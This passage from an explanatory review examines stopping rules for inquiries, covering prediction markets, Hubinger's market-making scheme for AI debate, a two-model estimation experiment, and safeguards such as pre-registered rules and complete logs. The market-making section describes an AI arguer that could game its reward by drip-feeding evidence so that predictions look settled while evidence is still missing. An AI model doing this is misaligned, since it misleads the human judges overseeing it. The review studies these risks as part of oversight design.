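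*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticises a simpler design, in which an ordinary market pays out at its own final price. Traders in such a market have reason to care only about what later traders will pay, as in a bubble, and not about the truth. The review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this is no evidence for the design, because the traders had expected payouts based on the real results.

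### Stopping when the predicted verdict settles

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes ending an inquiry when no further argument is likely to change the judge's mind. One AI model predicts what the judge, a person, will eventually believe about a question. A second model then shows the judge the argument that would move their opinion furthest from that prediction. The first model makes a new prediction, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. If the second model is good at finding arguments, a stable prediction suggests that it has no persuasive ones left.

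The main objection, which readers raised in the comments, is that a person whose mind no longer changes may still be wrong. For example, a false argument might be more convincing than any correct reply.

The second model may also have an incentive to prolong the process. If it earns a reward each time it changes the person's mind, it can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces, much as the AI provider earns more by adding answers. This could also make the predictions look settled while most of the evidence is still missing. Hubinger proposes training the model to optimize only for the effect of its next argument. One commenter doubted that the process would then reliably settle on the truth.

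*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with two copies of the same AI model and no human judge. One copy estimated the probability that a claim was true, and the other argued for changing the estimate. The exchange ended when the last three estimates lay within 0.2 of one another, or after ten estimates. Compared with the first estimate, accuracy rose in 58 of 80 combinations of model and task and fell in 22, with changes ranging from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 20.

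Gho and colleagues argue that this rule has a better mathematical basis than a fixed number of debate rounds, but its limits of 0.2 and ten are also choices. Estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 would end the process, even though they have crossed the midpoint and are still rising. The researchers also did not test a model that was trying to deceive the other.

### Written rules, complete logs and capped cases

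An organisation can limit these problems by keeping a dated record of its stopping rule that it can't later change. The record should name the person who applies the rule and specify which judgments count, what the cap is and what happens when a case reaches it.

A stopping rule can be unfair even if it is written down beforehand. The chair could announce in advance that she will call a vote when favourable letters outnumber unfavourable ones by one, follow the rule exactly and still get half of the bad candidates hired. Before approving a rule, somebody without a stake in the result should calculate how often it would lead to the wrong decision under each hypothesis.

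A log of every judgment, including discarded ones, protects against selective reporting. Henry and Ottaviani note that a company that does its research in private but can prove its results has no advantage over one that works in public, provided the regulator can see how long the research lasted. In the hiring example, three favourable letters out of three are strong evidence, because a bad candidate gets them only 4% of the time. But if the chair secretly collects nine letters, a bad candidate has a 62% chance of getting at least three favourable ones, and the chair can show the committee only those. Nobody who gains from the result should control the log, because the dishonest provider that Qiu and colleagues describe could produce a list that looked complete and correct.

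Organisers should report cases that ended at the cap separately, with the votes at that point, because those cases never met the stopping condition. In Morandi's test of AI panel discussions, nearly all the general exam questions reached the cap, but the panel was usually right, so a report that gave only its accuracy would have hidden how rarely the discussions met the stopping condition. The default decision at the cap also matters, because if a product wins approval whenever time runs out, its maker can get approval just by keeping the inquiry open until then.
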